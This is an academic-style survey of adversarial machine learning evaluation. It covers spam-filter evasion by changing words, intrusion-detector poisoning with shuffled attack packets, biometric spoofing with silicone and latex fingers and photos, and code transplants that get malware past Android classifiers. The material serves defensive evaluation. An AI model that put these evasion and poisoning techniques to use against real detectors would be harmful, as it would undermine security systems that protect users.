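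Biggio and colleagues object that a full analytical model of the problem and the attacker may be very difficult to develop for a real application. Simulation requires only a data set and a way to alter it. However, its results are established only for that data, and the choice of "optimal" attack strategy may be a matter of judgement. In their intrusion detection example, the attacker adds harmless packets to the training data, giving them the same byte frequencies as the later intrusions. Biggio and colleagues argue intuitively that this shifts the detector's model of normal traffic toward the intrusions, but they don't prove that it is the best attack.

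In practice the two approaches overlap. Kloft and Laskov also studied a detector that makes room for each new input by discarding the stored input most similar to it. They expected this detector to be harder to attack because it preserves the variety of the stored inputs. They couldn't analyse a whole sequence of attack inputs mathematically, so they simulated one, with 100 stored points and 500 attack inputs. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack inputs. When the inputs had many features, it moved even faster than under the simpler rules.

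Cárdenas and colleagues tried a compromise, in which the evaluator measures a detector's error rates on data, then assumes an attacker can worsen them by a stated margin. They tested it on the 1998 DARPA recordings with a simple detector that raises an alarm when a program receives an unusually long input. In two weeks of data, the best length limit gave an average penalty of 0.028 per program run, counting 100 for a false alarm and 850 for a missed intrusion. In three other weeks, the same limit gave an average penalty of 0.069.

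They then chose the limit again, this time assuming that 10% of intrusions would get past the detector and that false alarms would rise slightly. This gave a higher limit with a predicted worst-case cost of 0.052, and the actual cost in the three other weeks was 0.027. The allowance clearly helped, but nobody in the recordings was trying to evade this detector. The test therefore shows that the method copes with ordinary differences between periods, but gives little indication of how large a margin would be needed against a real attacker.

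### Attackers who are not rational

The 2014 model assumes that attackers make the best use of what they know and can do. Dalvi and colleagues called such optimal play "highly unrealistic" in spam filtering. Spammers are presumably sometimes lazy or mistaken, or copy each other's tricks without testing them.

A real attacker may make mistakes or have a different goal from the one the designer assumed. This is not a problem if the designer only wants to know the worst that an attacker could do within stated limits. Cárdenas and Baras point out that in an evaluation attack, the classifier will then do no worse than predicted, although the prediction may be too pessimistic. In a base system attack, however, the evaluator predicts the damage from a particular goal, and an attacker who departs from that goal can do more harm than predicted.

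The risk is greater when the defence itself assumes a rational attacker. Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter looks for messages that disguise some spam with as little change as possible. Suppose a spammer adds several more words than necessary, so that the message would still get past the ordinary filter if any one of the added words were missing. The improved filter then treats the message as undisguised and falls back on the ordinary naive Bayes verdict, which is that the message is legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues mention suboptimal attackers as a topic for future work.

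A rational attacker may also have a goal the designer didn't expect. A designer who assumes that attackers want to deliver spam will not simulate the competitor in Nelson and colleagues' test, who wants the filter to block a rival's bid. In the 2014 model, that competitor needs a second scenario with its own goal, knowledge and capability. The model makes such a scenario easier to think of, but it provides no way to know when the list of scenarios is complete.

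### Who decides what is realistic

Biggio and colleagues leave the designer to judge whether an attack scenario is realistic. They found that a face and fingerprint system did badly against perfect fakes, but say that this conclusion applies "as far as this attack scenario is deemed to be realistic". They also make several such judgements themselves. They assume that an impostor can fake only one trait at a time. They also assume that a network attacker controls at most half of the training data, because they consider control of the majority unrealistic.

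According to Cárdenas and colleagues, how closely their worst case matches reality depends on how accurately the evaluator understands the detector and its environment, including how easily intruders can evade the detector. NIST's taxonomy makes no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application.

The designer usually knows the application best, but a designer who judges which attack scenarios are realistic and wants the classifier to pass can dismiss the harder ones. Writing the scenario down at least lets other people see that judgement and dispute it.

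Evidence can also replace some of the judgement. A designer can compare Lowd and Meek's count of test messages with the number one sender could get through before the provider noticed. For the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, the most important assumption is the attacker's share of the traffic, which a network operator can estimate. Where no such evidence exists, the designer can repeat the test with a range of limits on the attacker. Biggio and colleagues do this in their spam and intrusion detection examples, so a reader who thinks 50 changed words is too many can look at the result for 10.

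## From a scenario to attacked test data, with a spam filter as the example

Designers can measure a classifier's performance only on data, so they must first turn an attack scenario into test data. Biggio and colleagues do this with a probability model of attacked data and an algorithm that draws samples from it. Their first worked example is a spam filter simple enough that a reader can find the best attack by hand.

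### The data model

In the model, every sample comes from three random draws. The first gives its class Y, legitimate or malicious. The second gives A, which is true if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false otherwise. The third gives its features X. The probability of any combination is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

p(Y) is the proportion of each class, p(A | Y) is the share of each class that the attacker has manipulated, and p(X | Y, A) is the distribution of the features for each class, with and without manipulation. These factors match the three strategy items in the attack scenario, so a designer who has filled in the scenario already has most of the model. Training data and test data each have their own version of the model, because an attack may change one but not the other.

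Anything the attack doesn't touch stays as it was in the collected data, D. The unmanipulated samples of each class follow the distribution

p(X | Y, A = false) = p_D(X | Y)

and the class proportions stay at p_D(Y) unless the attacker changes them. The model therefore keeps the stationarity assumption, but only for the part of the data that the attacker leaves alone. In an exploratory attack, that part includes all the training data.

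Suppose the attacker manipulates a fifth of the malicious samples, and the classifier catches 95% of the untouched ones and 10% of the others. Its detection rate is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%

If the attacker manipulated every malicious sample, the rate would be 10%.

Biggio and colleagues suggest that a designer concerned about drift could let the distribution of untouched samples change over time, and make the attack samples depend on it. To model attackers who combine several kinds of manipulation, such as an impostor who may fake a face, a fingerprint or both, they suggest replacing A with one true-or-false variable for each kind. None of their worked examples uses either extension.

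### The sampling algorithm

The algorithm builds a training set or a test set of n samples. Its inputs are n, the proportions p(Y) and p(A | Y), and a source of features for each combination of class and manipulation. The source can be a formula for p(X | Y, A) or, if there isn't one, a stored set of examples D(y, a). The algorithm has eight lines:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 6 n times.
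3. Draw a class y from p(Y).
4. Draw a from p(A | Y = y), which decides whether this will be an attack sample.
5. Draw the features x from the formula for this y and a, if there is one. Otherwise pick an example at random from D(y, a), and leave it there so that it can come up again.
6. Add the pair (x, y) to S.
7. End the loop.
8. Return S.

With n = 1,000, equal classes and the proportions from the example above, S contains about 500 legitimate samples, 400 untouched malicious ones and 100 attack samples. The classifier catches about 380 of the 400 and 10 of the 100. That is 390 of the 500 malicious samples, or 78% again.

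Line 6 records the class but not *a*. An attack sample keeps its true class, so a disguised spam that the filter lets through counts as an error. To measure the filter's performance on attack samples alone, the designer has to store *a* as well.

The older ad hoc techniques are used at line 5. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of emails, so a designer will usually need stored sets. Two of these, D(legitimate, false) and D(malicious, false), are the legitimate and malicious samples already collected. If the scenario calls for the other two, the designer can fill them using any technique that produces attack samples. To reproduce Wittel and Wu's test, D(malicious, true) would contain their spam padded with common words. To reproduce the biometric tests, it would contain impostors' scores with one score replaced by a genuine user's. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

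The technique also determines how many distinct attack samples are possible. If it changes each collected spam in one fixed way, 5,000 spams give at most 5,000 distinct attack samples, no matter how many the algorithm draws. If it can generate any number of samples, as Wittel and Wu could by picking words at random, the designer doesn't need a stored set and can make a new attack sample each time line 5 requires one.

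Some causative attacks don't fit this scheme because each attack sample depends on the ones before it, so a designer can't prepare the samples in advance and draw them in random order. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, for example, the attacker places each input according to where the earlier ones have moved the detector's centre. Biggio and colleagues also cite Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) as a case.

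For these attacks, the algorithm works in a different order. It first draws all n pairs of y and a, then fills in the features of the untouched samples, and finally makes the attack samples one at a time, each based on the training set built so far. The attack samples are therefore no longer independent draws from a single distribution.

### The four steps

Biggio and colleagues set out the whole procedure as four steps, which the designer repeats for each scenario of interest:

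1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and work out the strategy that follows.
2. Translate the strategy into p(Y), p(A | Y) and p(X | Y, A) for the training data and for the test data, and prepare any stored sets.
3. Split the collected data into one or more pairs of training and test sets, as in cross-validation, and run the algorithm on whichever sets the attack affects.
4. Train the classifier on each training set, test it on the matching test set, and average the results.

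The last two steps are ordinary performance evaluation on altered data. Biggio and colleagues expect the estimates to have about the same bias and variance as cross-validation estimates, because the resampling is the same. This expectation covers only the statistical error in measuring the chosen attack's effect, and the evaluator may still have chosen the wrong attack.

The table shows the second step for their spam filter, where the attack is exploratory, and for their intrusion detector, where it is causative.

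| | Spam filter | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of the training data | As collected | Up to 50%, set by the attacker |
| Attack samples among the malicious training data | None | All |
| Malicious share of the test data | As collected | As collected |
| Attack samples among the malicious test data | All | None |
| Source of the attack samples | Test spam with up to n changed words | Byte frequencies of the test intrusions |

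### The best attack on a linear filter

In the spam example, the spammer wants to get as much spam as possible past the filter. The spammer knows which words the filter uses, their weights and the threshold, but can't influence the training data. In each test spam, the spammer can add or disguise up to n words. Biggio and colleagues point out that knowing the training data or getting feedback from the filter would not help, because the spammer already knows everything that affects the filter's decisions.

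The filter is linear, which means that it adds up word weights:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₀

Each x is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, and w₀ is a constant called the bias. The filter classifies the email as legitimate if g(x) is below 0. The spammer tries to make g(x) as low as possible with at most n changes.

A change lowers the score only if it adds a missing word with a negative weight or disguises a word with a positive weight that the spam already contains. Either change lowers the score by the absolute value of the word's weight. Because the score is a sum, the effect of one change doesn't depend on the others, so the best n changes are the n helpful ones with the largest absolute weights. To find them, the spammer goes through the words from largest to smallest absolute weight, adds each negative word that is missing and disguises each positive word that is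 present, and stops after n changes or when the words run out.

Suppose a filter has a bias of −1 and gives weights to four words: "cheap" (2.0), "mortgage" (1.5), "thesis" (−1.8) and "meeting" (−1.0). A spam that contains "cheap" and "mortgage" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. In decreasing order of absolute weight, the words are "cheap", "thesis", "mortgage" and "meeting".

| Changes allowed | Latest change | Score | Verdict |
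|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.5 | Spam |
| 1 | Disguise "cheap" | 0.5 | Spam |
| 2 | Add "thesis" | −1.3 | Legitimate |
| 3 | Disguise "mortgage" | −2.8 | Legitimate |
| 4 | Add "meeting" | −3.8 | Legitimate |

If the spam had already contained "thesis", it would have scored 0.7 at the start, and disguising "cheap" would have been enough. The spammer would then skip "thesis", since adding it again would change nothing, and go on to "mortgage".

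The rule of changing the words with the largest weights first is older than the 2014 paper. Biggio and Roli trace it to work on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek.

A spammer allowed four changes makes all four, although two are enough to get past this filter. The extra changes help because a designer can move the threshold, and a spam that scores −3.8 gets past stricter settings than one that scores −1.3 does. Making all four also suits Biggio and colleagues' measure, AUC10%, which depends only on how the spam scores compare with the legitimate scores. The legitimate scores don't change, and no other attack within the limit can give any spam a lower score, so the result is the worst possible AUC10% for that filter, mail and number of changes.

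The tester can run this attack by switching ones and zeros in the list that records which words each test spam contains, without writing any emails.

### Eight filters and 20,000 emails

Biggio and colleagues imagine a designer who has to choose between two kinds of linear filter and decide how many words the filter should use. One kind is logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek called maximum entropy. The other is the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

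The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spams. The experiment used the first 20,000 in chronological order, with the first 10,000 for training the filters and the next 10,000 for testing them. The filters therefore classified newer emails than they had trained on, as they would in use.

They split the training emails into words the way SpamAssassin does and ranked the words by information gain, which measures how much a word's presence or absence helps distinguish spam from legitimate mail. They kept the top 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words and trained an SVM and a logistic regression filter on each set, making eight models. The SVM's setting C controls how heavily it penalises errors on the training data. They chose the value of C that gave the highest AUC10% in cross-validation on the training data. They trained the logistic regression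 filters with online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each message.

The sampling algorithm makes little difference in this example because every malicious test sample is an attack sample, so there is no mixture of altered and unaltered spam to get right. The algorithm draws 10,000 emails with replacement from the legitimate test mail and the altered spam, so it picks some emails several times and misses more than a third. Altering each test spam once and using the whole test set would have given nearly the same result. The algorithm is more useful when the attacker controls only part of a class, or some share of the training data.

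Without an attack, the eight models performed very similarly, so a designer who saw only that result could have picked any of them. AUC10% fell for all of them as the number of changed words rose, and it reached zero after 30 to 50 changes, depending on the model. At that point, even a filter set to block a tenth of all legitimate mail would have caught no spam.

But they fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the other seven models at every number of changes, so Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer should choose it.

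### Why some filters fall more slowly

Biggio and colleagues don't explain this ranking, but later work suggests a reason. Demontis (2018), in *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, shows that the most a spammer can lower the score of a linear filter is

largest absolute weight × number of changed words

In the example above, two changes could lower the score by at most 2 × 2.0 = 4.0, and they lowered it by 3.8. This is why a filter with many small weights, like the second invented filter in the opening section, is harder to fool than one with a few large weights. A larger vocabulary lets a filter spread the evidence over more words, though it may not do so.

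Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this idea on the same email collection. They trained five versions of the SVM that differed only in how they penalised large weights. The standard SVM penalises the sum of the squared weights. The infinity-norm SVM penalises only the largest weight, which tends to make the weights equal. They used 200 words as features, trained on 500 emails, tested on another 500, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The infinity-norm SVM was the most robust as the number of changed words increased.

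*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) reports a similar pattern on TREC 2007 with 1,000 words. All its classifiers did very well without an attack, and the two with more uniform weights lost performance more slowly under attack.

Designers often reduce a spam filter's vocabulary to save computing time, but Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that this may make the filter much easier to evade without changing its accuracy. This fits the success of the 20,000-word model, although it doesn't explain why logistic regression did better than the SVM with the same words.

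### Reading a security evaluation curve

Biggio and Roli's security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against attack strength, such as the number of changed words or the share of the training data that the attacker controls. At zero strength, the curve gives the result of ordinary performance evaluation. The rest of the curve shows how quickly performance falls as the attack gets stronger.

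A single number leaves out much of this. Zhang and colleagues describe "hardness of evasion", the average minimum number of changes that gets a malicious sample past the classifier. Suppose that with one filter every spam needs ten changes, while with another half the spam needs one change and the other half needs nineteen. Both filters have a hardness of evasion of 10. Against a spammer who can change five words, the first filter catches everything and the second catches half. Against one who can change fifteen, the first catches nothing and the second still catches half. The filters' detection curves cross, so the better filter depends on how many words the designer thinks a spammer can change.

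Biggio and Roli prefer the curve for a related reason. It shows the designer how much performance is lost for any given limit on the attacker, whereas finding the smallest change that fools the classifier on each sample gives only an average level of change.

Filters that perform very differently can have the same AUC10%, the measure on the curve's vertical axis. A filter scores 0.05 if it catches half of the spam at every false positive rate up to 10%, but also if it catches none at rates below 5% and all of it above. The second filter would be useless to someone willing to lose only one legitimate email in a thousand, so the designer should also check the detection rate at the threshold they intend to use.

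The other is the attack behind the curve. A more capable attacker can do whatever a weaker one could, so the curve can't rise under the best attack. If it rises by more than noise, the simulated attack is weaker than the best one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses the same kind of plot as the main tool for evaluating classifiers, calls it a "robustness–perturbation curve", and notes that simulated attacks only estimate the curve. The attack on the eight linear filters is exact, so this problem doesn't arise for them.

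### Choosing a model with the curve

In the spam example, all eight models do equally well on ordinary mail, so the designer can simply choose the more secure one. The choice is harder for the intrusion detector, an SVM trained only on normal traffic. The designer has to set γ, which controls how far the influence of each training packet reaches. With a large γ, the detector accepts traffic close to individual training packets, while a small γ gives a smoother model of normal traffic.

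Biggio and colleagues trained this detector on 20,000 normal packets and added as many as 20,000 attack packets. Their collection had only 205 intrusions to copy, so at the maximum each would have appeared about 98 times. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it became worse once about 1% of the training data (about 200 packets) came from the attacker. With γ = 0.01, performance stayed almost the same until the attacker controlled more than 30% of the training data, and then fell only slightly.

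They recommend giving up a little accuracy and choosing 0.01, unless the designer thinks an attacker couldn't control more than 1% of the training data. This is a reasonable way to use the curve, because the designer only has to judge whether the attacker's strength is likely to exceed the point where the curves cross, not exactly how strong the attacker will be.

A designer with many candidate models may want a rule instead of a plot. Zhang and colleagues choose a vocabulary by maximising

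G + λS

where G is the classifier's estimated performance on ordinary data, S is its hardness of evasion, and λ says how much the designer cares about security. They know of no way to estimate S without simulating attacks, so their method has to train and attack a classifier for each vocabulary it considers. The value of λ is a judgement about the application, and the method can't supply it.

Demontis and colleagues use a cheaper stand-in for security, the evenness of the weights:

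E = (sum of absolute weights) / (number of words × largest absolute weight)

E is 1 if all the weights are the same size. In the four-word filter above, E is 6.3 / (4 × 2.0), or about 0.79. When they tuned their SVMs for spam, they added 0.2 × E to the ordinary performance score, plus a smaller bonus for weights of exactly zero, because zero weights make a filter faster.

E doesn't always match the result of the simulated attack. Demontis and colleagues also tested detectors of harmful PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but couldn't easily remove them. One of their SVMs had less even weights than the standard version but was more secure. E didn't reflect this because it doesn't account for which changes the attacker can make. The researchers suggest using a different measure for each kind of manipulation, although they consider the problem minor. A designer who uses E to narrow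 down the candidates should still simulate the attack on those that remain.

### How far the spam ranking carries

A 2020 survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, summarises the spam experiment as showing that logistic regression is more robust than the SVM. This is broader than the result, because Biggio and colleagues single out one logistic regression model, the one with 20,000 words, and their comparison comes from a single split of one email collection.

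The SVMs might also have done better with different settings. Biggio and colleagues chose C for its performance on ordinary mail, and Demontis and colleagues later found that the choice of penalty could drastically change an SVM's security. The experiment compares eight particular filters, so treating it as a comparison of two kinds of learning algorithm would be risky.

The ranking also comes from attacks by a spammer who knows every weight. It might change for a spammer who knows less, as it did for Lowd and Meek's two filters, but Biggio and colleagues tested only this scenario. A designer who expects spammers to know less would have to repeat the four steps with that assumption in the first one.

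The figure of 30 to 50 words depends heavily on the details. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) followed the 2014 recommendation to state the attacker's knowledge and capability, and attacked logistic regression filters trained on TREC mail. Their spammer again knew every weight, but could only add words. Adding seven words got every spam past the filter trained on the 2006 collection. Four were enough for the filter trained on the 2007 collection, which had been 99.7% accurate before the attack.

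Their spammer was more restricted than the one in the 2014 experiment but needed only about a tenth as many changes. The training method may explain part of this gap. Fleshman and colleagues used the lasso, a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the filter depends on fewer words. The two studies also measured different things. Fleshman and colleagues counted a spam as a success once the filter classified it as legitimate, whereas AUC10% reaches zero only when all the spam would also get past a filter set to block 10% of legitimate mail. Neither study shows how much each difference contributes to the gap.

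Fleshman and colleagues then trained filters with no negative weights. Adding words to a message can't lower the score such a filter gives it, so their attack failed completely, and the filter's curve under that attack would be flat. But this constraint reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 mail and from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 mail.

A filter whose curve is flat in one scenario can still be vulnerable in another. Suppose the four-word filter lost its two negative weights. The spam that contains "cheap" and "mortgage" would again score 2.5, and adding words could not lower that score. But the spammer in the 2014 scenario can also disguise words. Disguising "cheap" lowers the score to 0.5, and then disguising "mortgage" lowers it to −1, so the spam still gets through after two changes, as it did before. Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer could get past their filters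 by removing words that suggest spam, but argue that forcing spammers to do this is worthwhile because it takes more effort.

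## Whether simulated attacks resemble real ones

In their 2014 spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues altered lists of words rather than emails, but a real spammer has to send a message that somebody can read. They took similar shortcuts in the same paper's biometric and intrusion detection experiments, changing matching scores without making a fake finger and byte frequencies without building a packet. The value of the results depends on whether a real attacker could have produced the same numbers.

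### Changing features and changing objects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate two kinds of attack. An attack in the problem space alters a real object, such as an email or a program. An attack in the feature space alters only the numbers that the classifier computes from the object. Let φ be the function that turns an object z into its features x. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the classifier accept x + δ, but the attacker then still needs a real object z′ with

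φ(z′) = x + δ

A simulated attack may produce a feature vector that no real object has. Suppose a spam filter has one feature for the word "free" and another for the phrase "free shipping". If the simulation switches off the first and leaves the second on, no email can match the result. In other cases many objects match, such as messages that use the same words in a different order. For software, the feature mapping φ usually can't be inverted, so an attacker has to edit real programs and check what features result.

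Editing also has side effects. A spammer who adds the word "meeting" and wants the message to read naturally will write a sentence around it, and the filter has weights for the other words in that sentence too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features, and they can make the message more or less likely to get past the filter.

Their paper lists four constraints that the designer of an attack should state: which changes the attacker can make, what must still work afterwards, whether the object would look normal to a person, and which processing steps, such as removing dead code, the changes must survive. The table applies these constraints to the 2014 experiments and shows the assumptions behind each one.

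| Constraint | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint system | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The spammer can add or disguise any word the filter uses | The impostor can obtain a real user's score for one trait | The attacker can choose every byte frequency of an injected packet |
| What must keep working | The spam still makes its pitch | The sensor reads the fake | Nothing, since injected packets don't have to break in |
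| Plausibility | Recipients aren't put off by the changes | No guard is watching the sensor | Nobody inspects the training traffic |
| Processing | The filter doesn't undo the disguises | No liveness detection stops the fake | No check on the training traffic removes the packets |

Pierazzi and colleagues tested a problem-space attack on Android malware classifiers, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their method transplants working code from one program into another. It got malicious apps past DREBIN, a well-known classifier, and Sec-SVM, a version hardened against attack. Making each app took a few minutes on average. They also found faults in earlier simulated attacks on malware classifiers. One added unnecessary entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions, and a simple check for unused permissions could remove them. Another changed programs so heavily that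 many failed to run.

Feature-space tests can exaggerate the threat because they allow impossible changes, but they can also understate it. Pierazzi and colleagues found that the usual limit on the number of changed features matters less for real programs. A transplanted piece of code may change many features at once, and the attacker doesn't mind as long as the app still works. A test that stops at 30 changed features could therefore miss an attack that changes 300 and is no harder to carry out. The limit makes more sense for spam, since every disguised word makes the sales pitch a little harder to read. A designer who draws a security evaluation curve has to choose a measure of attack strength that reflects how much the changes hinder the attacker.

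### Perfect copies of a face or a finger

In the biometric experiment, Biggio and colleagues tested the common belief that a system combining two traits is safer against fakes. They used a public set of matching scores for 517 people from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each matcher, the set has one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person, or 517 genuine and 266,772 impostor samples in all. They paired the scores of one face matcher with those for the left index finger, trained the likelihood ratio rule on 80% of the samples, and tested it on the other 20%.

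Each fake is a perfect replica, as in the test by Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, so the impostor gets a real user's score for one trait. The impostor doesn't know how the system combines the scores.

They then considered a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors. Impostors got in about 10% of the time with a perfect copy of the victim's face and about 70% of the time with a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

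Biggio and colleagues conclude that the combined system is no more secure than either matcher alone. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they didn't measure how often a fingerprint matcher alone would accept a perfect copy. The result shows that an impostor with one very good fake can often get past a system that checks two traits.

The test is also smaller than the number of impostors suggests. A fifth of the 517 genuine samples is about 103, so roughly 53,000 simulated fakes shared about a hundred real fingerprint scores. A few unusually good or bad readings among those hundred could shift the 70% noticeably.

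### The same assumption tested with real fakes

By 2014 Biggio and colleagues had evidence that assuming perfect replicas can be too pessimistic. *Robustness of multi-modal biometric verification systems under realistic spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2011) checked the worst-case results against realistic fakes. A larger study, *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012), confirmed that an impostor can defeat a combined system by faking one trait, but found that the worst-case assumption can overstate the danger.

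Zahid Akhtar, a co-author of both papers, describes this work in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012). He used fake fingers made of silicone, latex, gelatine and alginate. Volunteers pressed their fingers into a soft mould, which is the easiest case for the attacker because the victim cooperates. The silicone set had 142 fingers, and each of the others had 80.

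The fake faces came from three sources. For the first, the testers showed the camera a laptop screen displaying photographs taken under conditions like those at the sensor. For the second, 25 people supplied personal photographs of the kind an attacker might find on a social network. The third was a public collection of printed photographs.

Like Ling and colleagues, Akhtar tested on randomly paired "virtual" users. He trained the fusion rules on 40% of these users, tested them on the rest, and averaged 25 runs. He also simulated perfect replicas on the same data, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows how often the system accepted each kind of fake at the setting where it accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. The sum rule adds the two matching scores.

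| Fake | Likelihood ratio, real fakes | Likelihood ratio, perfect replicas | Sum rule, real fakes | Sum rule, perfect replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latex finger | 56.2% | 92.4% | 21.7% | 62.7% |
| Silicone finger | 10.0% | 94.0% | 0.55% | 33.6% |
| Photo on a laptop screen | 0.14% | 0.17% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| Personal photo | 0.08% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 14.0% |

For fingerprints, assuming a perfect replica overstated the danger in every row. Under the likelihood ratio rule, this assumption predicted about 1.6 times as many successful latex fakes as Akhtar observed, and more than nine times as many silicone ones. He explains that a fake finger rarely reproduces all the small ridge details that the matcher compares, and often adds flaws of its own.

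The results for faces depend on the photograph. A picture on a laptop screen scored almost as well as the real face, because it closely resembled the stored image and the screen added nothing that disturbed the matcher. Personal photographs, taken at other times and in other light, scored much more like an impostor's face. This difference doesn't show in the likelihood ratio columns because Akhtar's face matcher was much weaker than his fingerprint matcher, and even a perfect copy of the face didn't help an impostor much under that rule. The sum rule gives the face more influence, and there the simulation predicted that 14% of impostors with personal photographs would get in, but 0.18% did.

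These ratios can't correct the 10% and 70% from 2014, which came from different matchers and different people, but they suggest that 70% is far too high for most fake fingerprints an attacker could make. The general warning is better supported than that number, because a single silicone finger made an impostor about a hundred times more likely to get past the likelihood ratio rule, and a latex finger over five hundred times more likely.

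A test that is too pessimistic can also lead a designer to choose the wrong defence. Ling and colleagues' extended likelihood ratio rule, which did well against simulated fake faces, assumes that a successful fake scores exactly like the real trait. Akhtar tried the same rule on silicone fingers and personal photographs. It barely reduced the share of fake fingers accepted, from 10.0% with the ordinary rule to 9.6%, and it raised the share of genuine users rejected from 4.6% to 8.3%. The rejection rate varied a lot between runs, so that increase is uncertain.

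### Simulating a range of fakes

If perfect replicas are too strong, a tester can simulate weaker ones. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues had already proposed a fixed "fake strength" between 0 and 1. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, let the strength vary from one fake to the next. Each simulated fake gets the score

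S_F = α S_G + (1 − α) S_I

where S_G is a random genuine score, S_I is a random impostor score, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. With a fixed α, the model couldn't reproduce what happened with fake fingers. Most of them scored like an impostor's finger, while a few scored nearly as well as the real one, and those few are the ones that get in.

They fitted this model to the collections of real fakes and measured the impact of each kind by the probability that α exceeds 0.5.

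| Kind of fake | Impact |
|---|---|
| Fingers: silicone from a 2009 collection, and alginate | 0.28% |
| Fingers: gelatine | 12% |
| Fingers: silicone from a 2011 collection, and latex | 36% |
| Faces: personal photos and wearable 3D masks | 0.01% |
| Faces: printed photos | 90% |
| Faces: photos on a laptop screen | 99% |

They take the similarity of fits across sensors and matchers as evidence that the impact depends mainly on how the attacker makes the fake. If so, a designer could reuse the figures for a new system. But silicone appears in both the weakest and the strongest groups of fake fingers, so knowing the material isn't enough to predict the impact.

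Biggio and colleagues also tested the 2016 model on fakes they had not used to build it. The fake fingers were made of materials such as Ecoflex and Play-Doh, and the fake faces were bent photographs, photographs with the eyes cut out, and videos. They set each fusion rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The likelihood ratio rule accepted 37.8% of the fake fingers, close to the 41.8% predicted under the model's high-impact scenario. It accepted 3.1% of the fake faces, compared with a prediction of 51.8%, so a designer who planned for the worst known kind of fake face would have overestimated the acceptance rate by a factor of about 17.

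The paper concludes that the method can reliably predict performance under new kinds of fakes, because the observed results nearly always fell inside the model's confidence bands. This is weak evidence because the bands cover every impact from 0 (a useless fake) to 1 (an essentially perfect one), so the results for almost any fake would fall inside them.

A harder test is whether the system that does best in simulation also does best against real attacks. Biggio and colleagues compared ten fusion rules by an average error that gave half the weight to ordinary impostors and a quarter each to fake fingers and fake faces. Under simulated high-impact fakes, a support vector machine (SVM) trained on simulated fakes had the lowest error, 14.0%, and multiplying the two scores came second, with 17.1%. With real fakes the order reversed, and multiplication had an error of 7.1% against 9.3% for the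 SVM. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so neither rule was clearly better against the real fakes, even though the SVM had ranked first in simulation.

Laboratories need common measures to compare results from tests with physical fakes. When the 2016 study appeared, the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, was still in draft. The draft uses the term "presentation attack" for showing a fake to a sensor. Its attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that a liveness check classifies as live, and its normal presentation classification error rate is the share of live traits that the check classifies as fake. Biggio and colleagues warn against confusing these rates with the false acceptance rate under attack, which their own tests measure. The draft rates describe only the liveness check. A fake that passes it must still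 match the victim's template, so the full system may accept fewer fakes than the liveness check does.

### Teaching a detector with shuffled packets

The intrusion detection experiment raises different problems because the attacker tampers with the training data. The detector is a one-class SVM, trained only on traffic presumed to be normal, and it counts byte values as PAYL does. Biggio and colleagues drew their traffic from about 1.7 million packets that one web server received over five days in 2006. They trained the detector on the first 20,000 packets of the first day and tested it on the first 20,000 of the second day, along with 205 intrusions from a public collection.

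The attacker's packets copy the byte frequencies of the later intrusions. With γ = 0.01 the detector withstood them until they made up more than 30% of the training traffic, but γ = 0.5 was the worse setting from about 1%. The reason lies in how the detector compares a packet x with a training packet z:

k(x, z) = exp(−γ ‖x − z‖²)

‖x − z‖² is the squared distance between the byte frequencies of packets x and z. When γ is large, the kernel value drops quickly with distance, so the detector's score forms a separate peak around each training packet, including the attacker's. The detector accepts the later intrusions because they fall on the peaks around the attacker's packets. When γ is small, the score is smoother and stays low where the intrusions lie, because the normal traffic is elsewhere.

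For the attack to work, the injected packets must have the byte frequencies of an intrusion without being one. A real intrusion might break something, and the operator would then discard that day's traffic. Biggio and colleagues point out that the attacker only has to shuffle an intrusion's bytes. Shuffling disables the intrusion, which needs its bytes in a particular order, but keeps the byte counts the same, just as "GET" and "TEG" contain the same letters. So in this case, at least in theory, it is easy to build real packets with the simulated feature values.

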